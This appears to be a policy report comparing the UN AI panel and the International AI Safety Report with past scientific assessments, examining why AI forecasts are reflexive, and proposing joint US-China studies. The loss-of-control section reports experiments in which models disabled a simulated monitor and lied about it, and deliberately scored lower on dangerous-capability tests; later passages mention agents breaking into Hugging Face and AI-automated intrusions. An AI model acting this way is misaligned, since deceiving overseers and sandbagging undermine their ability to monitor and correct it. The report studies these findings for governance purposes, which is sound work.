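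The UN panel gives its clearest account of disagreement in its chapter on the economy. Conservative estimates suggest AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. A survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters found that they disagreed more about how the economy would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance.

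### Loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only through extreme sacrifices. This would require systems that can escape control, tend to use that ability, and have enough access to computers or infrastructure to do harm.

The evidence so far comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would restrict their use. But models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks of a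 company that rents out computers.

Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also report that some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think it will never acquire the necessary abilities.

The UN panel cites similar experiments but does not present the sceptics' case. It warns that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing methods of oversight cannot manage it adequately. Bengio said at the launch that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. He was probably right, but his statement does not estimate how likely such harm is. Similarly, the biologists who wrote in 1983 that human extinction after a nuclear war could not be excluded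 gave readers no estimate of its likelihood.

The two bodies had firmer evidence on cyberattacks, and it changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers planted in real software. They also report that one AI company caught an attacker using its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion. They could not tell whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out entirely on its own.

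Five months later the UN panel could draw on results from Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from general release. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which AI must reproduce known software flaws, the best score had risen from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic itself, but Mozilla separately reported that AI had helped it fix 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month, up from the usual 20 to 30.

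Both bodies are much less certain about biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which one model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a weapon. But making a weapon also takes practical work, and studies of how much AI helps people with practical tasks have given mixed results. Some of these studies had few participants, and the law limits how realistic they can be. The UN panel lists biological weapons among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

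Loss of control over AI would harm both rivals, as nuclear winter would have. Of everything in these reports, it is therefore the most likely to make an agreement between the United States and China more attractive to both. AI that finds software flaws is different, because a government can use it against its rival. But the evidence on loss of control relies more on artificial experiments and guesses about future systems than the evidence on the other dangers does.

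### How the AI bodies differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How governments affect who takes part | They nominate authors, and the Bureau they elect makes the choice | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Government approval of the text | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
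| Time to produce a report | Several years | About a year | About three months for the preliminary report, then one report a year |
| Policy recommendations | None | No specific ones | None, according to its mandate |

The AI bodies can publish much sooner because they don't need government approval. But no government had to accept their conclusions, so a minister can disown an unwelcome finding more easily than if it were in an approved IPCC summary. Even the UN panel's own members describe their report as "a broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point.

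Climate scientists can also take their own measurements of the air and oceans, but much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies. The UN panel observes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that the companies largely design the tests. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders have reportedly got some models to show greater hacking skills than pre-release tests found.

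Companies that review the International AI Safety Report can at least correct errors. The 18 that reviewed the second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was Chinese, although that edition lists several Chinese models among the leading systems. The lack of Chinese companies is a weakness in any assessment that the US and Chinese governments might both rely on. With the acid rain model, by contrast, each government could check its own figures.

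Neither AI body is supposed to tell governments what to do. Bengio's team keeps to this fairly well, mostly describing possible safeguards and their weaknesses. The UN panel's mandate calls for work that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but its preliminary report goes further in places. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and identifies a "most urgent governance shift". It also suggests the United Nations as a promising place for a permanent dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. These proposals may seem sensible to many readers, but they make it harder to present the panel as purely scientific.

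### One panel or several

The UN panel argues for a central body. It considers other expert groups valuable but limited by region, subject or a lack of continuity, and it regards the United Nations as the main forum for dangers that cross borders. Poorer countries have the most to gain from a panel they help to choose. According to UN figures cited by the panel, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and most governments lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves.

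Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in 2024 for more than one international assessment of AI. A UN process could give many countries a voice and cover a wide range of subjects, while a separate group of scientists could report faster on the risks of the most advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues now describe a similar division of labour. They narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

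Several panels can also check one another, but only if they are independent. Bengio leads both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, and two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel repeatedly cites that report, and both use the same measurements of task length. Their agreement about the trend is therefore weak confirmation, just as agreement among the nuclear winter models was when they all used the same estimate of smoke.

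Proposals differ more sharply over how closely governments should be involved. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted experts to lead. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the second edition of Bengio's report, has argued that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, should lead the effort to form a scientific consensus for policymakers. Researchers who answer only to their colleagues can publish findings that a government would rather leave out. Guterres stresses instead that the UN panel's science comes from every region and is open to every government.

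Both bodies are insulated from governments but still depend on them. Britain's AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat for Bengio's report, and the British government owns the copyright. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private fund, help pay for the UN panel. None of this shows that a sponsor influenced a finding, but officials in Beijing may still distrust a report produced with the help of a British security institute.

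### American opposition and Chinese support

The United States objected that the UN panel exceeded the United Nations' mandate. This is hard to accept, given that the panel's task is to summarise published research. The General Assembly has commissioned expert studies before, including two on the effects of nuclear war, and its resolution limits the AI panel to non-military subjects. The objection is stronger if the worry is that an assessment will lead to UN rules. The panel reports to a dialogue on governing AI, and some passages of its preliminary report resemble recommendations, though nobody outside the panel could read them until almost five months after the vote.

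American opposition may have had little to do with AI science. The vote came a month after Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The country also leads the AI industry and may see little to gain from a forum in which every country has one vote. American officials were still willing to discuss AI with rivals, and Washington and Beijing announced their own dialogue in September 2026.

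China's vote is the clearest sign of its official position. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai, calls the panel a "high-level collaboration mechanism", but this favourable description by academics does not commit the Chinese government. Beijing also gives up little by supporting the panel, because the panel cannot inspect Chinese companies or examine Chinese military AI.

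The UN panel excludes military AI, which limits how much it can help rival states. It can report that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, but it cannot ask how either country's armed forces use their computing power. The count also leaves out any large cluster that a government has kept secret. American and Chinese officials may disagree about who would win an AI arms race, but the panel cannot get much of the relevant information because it is private.

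### Whether governments' expectations changed

There is no public evidence that either report has changed what the United States or China expects from the other. In forewords to the second edition of Bengio's report, a British minister called it "an essential tool" and an Indian minister said it was intended to help shape national strategies. Neither minister named a decision the report had changed. Guterres urged leaders to act on the UN panel's findings, but his appeal is not evidence that they have done so.

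This silence is weak evidence that the reports had no effect. Governments had the UN panel's report for only a few months in 2026, and the internal papers that could show an official revising an estimate often stay secret for decades. Still, the US and Chinese governments probably had less to learn than others, because both reports rely on published evidence, while officials in Washington and Beijing can question their own companies and read their own intelligence. The many governments that have neither source are likely to learn more from the reports, but they are not racing to build the most powerful systems.

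Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, makes a more modest claim for the panel, crediting it with putting the unequal effects of AI "into a shared scientific language for the first time". The panel has already adopted the term "evidence dilemma" from Bengio and colleagues, who use it for the choice between acting on AI before the evidence is good and waiting until it may be too late.

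Common terms can help negotiators avoid misunderstandings. If one side uses "loss of control" to mean an AI system that nobody can stop and the other uses it to mean a chatbot that says something its government dislikes, their diplomats could misunderstand each other, as American and Soviet scientists did over the mistranslated seismograph specifications. Bengio and colleagues have supplied a definition that experts nominated by both Britain and China had a chance to review. One panel has reused a phrase from another panel with the same chair, but that does not show that any government has adopted it.

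## Why forecasts of AI progress differ from physical measurements

An underground explosion at Semipalatinsk had the same yield whatever people later said about it. The date when AI can do a skilled person's job, however, depends partly on how much money and talent go into AI and how tightly governments restrict it. Investors and officials base those decisions partly on forecasts. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the likelihood of what it predicts.

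### Forecasts that change the outcome

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank that was sound but failed because depositors heard a rumour that it was insolvent and rushed to take out their money. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

In another of his examples, two rival nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's moves with more weapons, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. A forecast that AI will soon decide the balance of power could work the same way if each government responded by speeding up its own AI programme.

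People can also make a forecast wrong by reacting to it, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". A warning that dangerous AI is three years away might lead governments to restrict the technology, so that it takes ten. The forecasters would then appear mistaken, although their warning worked. Merton also noted the opposite case, in which a false prediction comes true because people act on it, and the prophet cites events as proof of having been right all along. Both effects make it hard to judge AI forecasters by their record.

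Moore's law, the rule that the power of computer chips doubles at regular intervals, is a forecast that has influenced its own outcome for decades. It began as an observation. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the American chip industry then used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and companies believed they would fall behind if they missed the target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Belief in the forecast cannot have been the only cause of this progress, since engineers still had to find ways to make transistors smaller.

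### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Let *F* be a published forecast of how many years AI will need to reach some capability, and *T* the number of years it actually needs. Suppose that short forecasts attract investment, so that

*T* = 4 + 0.5*F*

Suppose published forecasts influence investment, so that AI takes 4 years plus half the forecast time to develop. If forecasters publish 12 years, investors are in no hurry and AI takes 10. If they publish 4 years, investors spend heavily and AI takes 6. Only a forecast of 8 years comes true, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.

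Now suppose instead that short forecasts frighten governments into restraint:

*T* = 12 − 0.5*F*

A forecast that AI will take 12 years to reach some capability might leave governments relaxed, so that AI reaches it in only 6. A forecast of 4 years might lead governments to restrict AI, so that it takes 10. In this example, only a forecast of 8 years would come true.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people will react to the forecast, then to the corrected forecast, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within some limits and people's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

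If the outcome depends on the forecast and changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast is correct. This can be seen on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 30 years. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome cannot be above 30. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

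Finding that point is much harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. In the investment example, the correct forecast is 8 years if the response is 0.5, 10 years if it is 0.6, and 20 years if it is 0.8. Misjudging the response matters less when forecasts cause restraint, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 only moves the correct forecast from 8 years to 6.7. Forecasters therefore need to understand the response best when their forecasts intensify a race.

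*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

### Revising the forecast

Forecasters who do not know how people will respond to a forecast could try to learn by publishing one, watching how plans change, and then publishing the new date. The table shows successive forecasts from three groups of forecasters, all starting at 10 years.

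| How people respond | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: *T* = 4 + 0.5*F* | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.25 | 8.1 |
| Restraint: *T* = 12 − 0.5*F* | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 8.1 |
| Strong restraint: *T* = 20 − 1.5*F* | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 18.1 |

With strong restraint, a forecast of 8 years would still come true, but each revision makes the error 1.5 times as large. The philosopher Roger Buck read Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem as a claim about revisions that converge on the right answer. Their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". A correct forecast can exist even if no series of revisions leads to it.

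Computer scientists later met the same problem in machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They studied what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the results of its own decisions. The model settles down if

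*ε* < *γ* / *β*

*ε* measures how strongly people respond to a change in the model, while *γ* and *β* describe how the penalty for errors grows. If the penalty is the square of the error, *γ* and *β* are equal, and moving the AI forecast by one year must move the outcome by less than one year. The first two rows of the table meet this requirement, but the last does not.

Revising forecasts more cautiously can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, describes methods that slow retraining and prevent large jumps. If forecasters facing strong restraint move only halfway to the new date each time, their forecasts go from 10 to 7.5, 8.1 and 8.0. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that suitably cautious retraining can converge no matter how strongly predictions affect the outcome, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on them.

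These methods suit a bank with thousands of borrowers better than a forecast of AI, since the world will reach any given capability only once. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same predictive model always produces the same response from people, but governments that had already reacted to one forecast of eight years might react differently to a second.

### When no forecast is right, or two are

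Suppose governments have agreed to halt the largest AI projects if experts expect a dangerous capability within ten years. If the experts forecast ten years or less, governments halt the projects and the capability takes 15 years. If they forecast longer, governments do nothing and it takes 6. No forecast can be correct, because the outcome jumps from 15 years to 6 once the forecast passes ten. Experts who revised a forecast of 6 years to match the outcome would forecast 15, and would then have to revise it back to 6. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the revised forecasts alternate forever between two values.

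Governments can avoid this problem by acting on what AI has already done. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials rethink their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Publishing a forecast does not directly cause either condition to be met.

A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a forecast of 10 years or less would set off a crash programme that produces the capability in 6 years, while after a longer forecast it would take 15. A forecast of either 6 or 15 years would then come true if published. A scientific panel could not use evidence about the technology to choose between them, and if it chose 15 because it preferred a slower race, it would be making policy.

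Palacio-Vera finds something similar among people he calls "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If trackers fully believe a forecast, they can make it come true, even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome without announcing a forecast. Two governments that race only because each expects the other to race resemble trackers. But his model has a very large number of people, each too small to affect the outcome alone, whereas the United States and China can watch each other and bargain.

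Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters who choose partly at random can match outcomes on average however people respond to the forecast, even if they respond suddenly. Suppose an event happens whenever the published chance is below 50 per cent, and not otherwise. A forecaster who publishes either 49.9 or 50 per cent at random will see it happen about half the time, much as forecast. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be accurate on average yet explain none of the variation in outcomes, in which case two rival governments would learn nothing from them.

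### Evidence in the hands of developers

AI forecasters would face serious problems even if nobody reacted to their forecasts. In a RAND report drafted by language models under the direction of human researchers, Sarma and colleagues consider the use of AI in AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. But AI companies own the best data on it, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code. Outsiders rely largely on reports from the companies' researchers, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Optimistic forecasts also bring the companies money and staff.

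Two episodes show why outsiders are wary of AI test results. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots, but released a substantially different version to the public.

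Interested parties held the data in earlier cases too. The Soviet Union knew the yields of its own bombs, and mining companies knew their own costs. But the Soviet Union could not stop seismic waves from its tests from crossing the border, where other states could measure them. Outsiders can estimate how many chips an AI company has bought and how much it has invested, which Sarma and colleagues rate as the two most robust signals available, but neither shows what an unreleased model can do.

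AI tests also become less useful as models improve. In 2020 researchers introduced MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent at the time, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the exam hardly distinguishes between them. Some models' training data may also have included the questions, since GPT-4 could correctly guess a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time. Seismologists could use the same instruments year after year, but AI researchers must keep building harder tests, which makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

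AI risk is also harder to model. Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and giving each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can draw up such a list for AI systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended settings.

Finally, a measurement of AI can be useful to a rival. Learning that a Soviet bomb yielded 113 kilotons did not help anyone build one. But if testers show that a model can break into a certain kind of computer network, a rival may be able to learn how from their records. Even from a bare score, a rival can learn that a capability is within reach and worth pursuing. Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure", which could let a few officials see details that the public does not. But a country may most want to keep those details from the rival government's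 officials.

### How far apart the forecasts are

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Its apparent doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. The table extends a 12-hour time horizon by one year, using the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon after one year |
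|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours, or about one working week |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours, or about two working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours, or about five working weeks |

Analysts who agree on every measurement can therefore differ almost fivefold about the following year. Starting the trend line at a recent date captures any real acceleration but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. METR had earlier suggested that progress sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, notes that only six data points supported this. In the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov added newer results and found that the estimated doubling time since 2024 rose from 89 to 100 days. That small change would cut the projection from 206 hours to about 151.

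Forecasts also depend on the tasks and software used to test AI systems. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that a new set of tasks and testing software shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This raises the one-year projection from 56 hours to 83, although the AI systems had not changed.

Even the 12-hour starting point, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, has been revised. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. With the corrected data, the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, and the plausible range is 104 to 158 days. That range would put the horizon after a year between 60 and 137 hours.

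Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will next be faster or slower than expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made a month earlier already seem much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

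Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047.

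Part of this gap arises because the forecasts predict different things. The same survey also asked when machines would fully automate human labour, which requires companies to build the AI and employers to adopt it. The median answer was 2116, or 69 years later. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the wording of the question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Definitions do not explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Fearon's strictly rational model rules this out. A joint study can narrow such a disagreement only if the analysts can tell who reasons better, and AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check. A review of 95 older predictions about AI found no difference between those of experts and non-experts.

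### How much of the difference survives

Climate projections are reflexive too. Perdomo notes that they shape policies that affect the climate. A projection of 2.8°C of warming might persuade governments to cut emissions, which would make the projection wrong. The nuclear winter studies similarly depended on war plans that they could have influenced. If generals had read the TTAPS study and chosen other targets, its baseline scenario would no longer have matched their plans.

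Scientists dealt with this by making their forecasts conditional. TTAPS calculated the effects of several dozen wars, and the UN Environment Programme gives one figure for current policies and others that assume governments keep their promises. If a government cuts emissions, a different projection applies, but the projection for current policies has not been proved wrong. The estimates of Iran's progress were also conditional, because they were given in years after a decision.

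AI forecasters can also make conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that show how progress would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends using wording such as "if no action is taken" and presenting several scenarios side by side.

Making a forecast conditional removes less uncertainty for AI than for the climate. Once the amount and height of the smoke are known, physics determines how much sunlight gets through. Even when the amount of computing power is known, AI progress still depends on which methods researchers try and what companies keep secret, and both may change after people read the forecast. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, come closest to a law of nature. Sarma and colleagues rate them only moderately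 robust because they may fail when developers change how they design or test models.

| Statement | Can publishing it change whether it is true? |
|---|---|
| This explosion yielded 113 kilotons | No |
| This AI system completed half of these 12-hour tasks | No |
| If this much smoke rises this high, the land will cool by this much | No |
| If computing power grows this fast, AI will do month-long tasks by 2030 | Somewhat |
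| AI will do month-long tasks by 2030 | Yes |

A test of an existing AI system is much like a seismic measurement, because reading the result can't change what the system did. Developers can still tune their next model to the test. Nuclear weapons designers could similarly have muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but digging one would have been far harder than adjusting a model.

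Forecasts of AI progress differ most from physical measurements when they give a date without conditions. Stating conditions narrows the difference, but doesn't give outsiders access to companies' data or make a test last longer.

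## What the United States and China could assess together on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not agree to study anything together, but a joint assessment could help with some of the questions their officials are discussing.

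### Where the official talks stand

The United States and China use their AI dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and the next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

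Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had forecast that renting chips this way would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause in its own curbs on critical mineral exports. On 4 December its foreign ministry still warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

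Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included the agreement on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account does not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

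Accounts of the incident channel also differ. Xinhua and Bessent both described an agreement to establish one, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore it and says its scope remains unclear.

The governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. There is also no public sign that the governments have agreed on a joint assessment of AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

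### Four possible studies

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying that the other side is keeping an agreement may be suitable areas for cooperation.

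The table lists four possible studies, from the least to the most demanding.

| Study | Data it needs | What it discloses | Who could run it | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Descriptions of past and invented incidents | What each side considers serious | Officials and safety researchers | Whether an event calls for a warning |
| Shared indicators | Test scores, incident counts, perhaps chip numbers | Little, unless it includes chips | Universities or statistical agencies | How fast AI is improving |
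| Tests on the same model | A public model and agreed tasks | Something about each side's testing methods | Government testing centres | Whether the two sides' scores are comparable |
| Joint forecast | Trends in computing power and research, with stated assumptions | Each side's expectations, perhaps its plans | Independent experts who can reach officials | How long both have to prepare |

### A common vocabulary for incidents

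Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI incidents and levels of risk. The incident channel will need such terms. When VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked American specialists what should trigger a message, they gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

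In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The United States would have had to tell China about the break-in under Triolo's suggestion, but probably not under Chan's.

American and Chinese teams could separately classify the same set of AI incidents to find out, before a crisis, where they disagree about which ones require a warning. Suppose each team reads descriptions of 40 incidents and decides that 10 require a warning. If they make the same decision in 34 cases, they agree 85 per cent of the time. But both teams would report only 7 of the 13 incidents that at least one of them would report. In the other 6, one government would expect a warning that the other saw no reason to send.

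Nuclear regulators have used a common seven-level scale since 1990, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. A scale for AI would be harder to write because AI incidents have no equivalent of a radiation reading. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. That distinction is useful after an investigation, but officials may not know which kind of incident they face in the first hours, so they would also need a category for unknown causes.

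Common terms could also clarify what Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Experts from both countries could write such scenarios together without describing any real weapon.

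Even with a vocabulary for describing incidents, each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious ones, as Triolo points out.

### Indicators of progress

The number of advanced chips is one of the most reliable indicators of AI progress, but it would be among the hardest to share. If Chinese companies said how many chips they rented abroad, American officials would know where to enforce the new rules. Some chips in China may also be there illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips.

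The two countries would be safer beginning with the test scores of released models and the number of incidents of each type. Separate indicators could also prevent confusion about what the two sides are comparing. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, because a country can make worse chips and still train good models.

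### Both sides' tests on the same model

American and Chinese teams could test the same AI model, much as American and Soviet teams measured the same explosions in 1988. They would learn how much of the difference between American and Chinese scores comes from how each side tests.

The United States and China already have reason to compare their methods for testing AI models. In 2025 a testing centre in the US Commerce Department evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The Chinese government has little reason to trust this result, since the same department restricts China's access to chips.

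The teams could start with two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese. Anyone can download their parameters, so neither company would have to reveal a secret, and each team could use its own computers. To make sure they had the same version, the teams would compare cryptographic fingerprints, short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the file. They would also agree on the numerical precision, the time limit and the number of attempts.

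Each team would write half the tasks, and both would check the translations to avoid a mix-up like the one over seismographs in 1958. The tasks might test whether a model can repair ordinary software or whether it stops when told to. Testers could also look for early signs of loss of control, such as a model disabling a simulated monitoring system. The tests would leave out biological weapons and breaking into real software.

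Each team would then run all the tasks on both models, first with a simple testing program that both had approved and then with its own. A testing program determines which tools a model can use and whether it can check its work, so it can change the score considerably. Before exchanging results, each team would send the other a digital fingerprint of its results file, so that neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's.

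Some differences would be due to chance, because a model may solve a task once and fail the next time. For a success rate near 50 per cent, with *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the 95 per cent limit on the chance difference between the two teams is at most about

1.96 × √(0.5 / *nk*)

With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone could make the two scores differ by 14 percentage points. Five attempts at each task reduce that difference to 6 points. Suppose the teams make five attempts at each task and get these results for one of the models.

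| Testing program | Chinese team's score | American team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Common program | 50% | 51% |
| Each team's own program | 50% | 62% |

The difference of one point in the first row could easily be chance, so the teams are probably running the model in the same way. The 12 points in the second row are too many for chance, and most likely come from the American team's program. The teams could now estimate a correction *s* for converting a Chinese score, *p*<sub>C</sub>, into an American one, *p*<sub>A</sub>:

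ln(*p*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) = ln(*p*<sub>C</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)) + *s*

Here *s* is 0.49, so a Chinese score of 90 per cent would correspond to an American score of about 94 per cent. Adding 12 points instead would give an impossible score of 102 per cent.

The correction serves the same purpose as the one for the rock under Semipalatinsk, and it could be wrong for similar reasons. A program that helps a weak model may not help a strong one, so the teams would need to repeat the experiment with several models and kinds of task, rather than rely on a single case as the experts did in 1958.

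In 1988 the visitors had to measure an explosion without learning how the bomb worked. With a public model, the secrets are in the testing programs, including any techniques for bringing out abilities that a model does not normally show. Visiting observers could watch the other team load the model and see the tasks, final answers and scoring, but not the testing code or most of the step-by-step records. For one task in ten, chosen at random, both teams could examine the full record to check the scoring. The computers should have no internet connection, which would make it harder for visitors to copy data and for an AI agent to escape.

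In November 2024 testers from three friendly governments, the United States, Britain and Singapore, ran a simpler joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. China took no part, so the exercise is good evidence that such tests are practical but little evidence of whether rivals would accept them.

### A forecast with conditions

A joint forecast could follow the method of the American and Russian experts on Iran, who worked both in separate teams and together. Each team would first write its own forecast and state its assumptions. The two teams would then look for the assumption that explains most of the difference between their forecasts.

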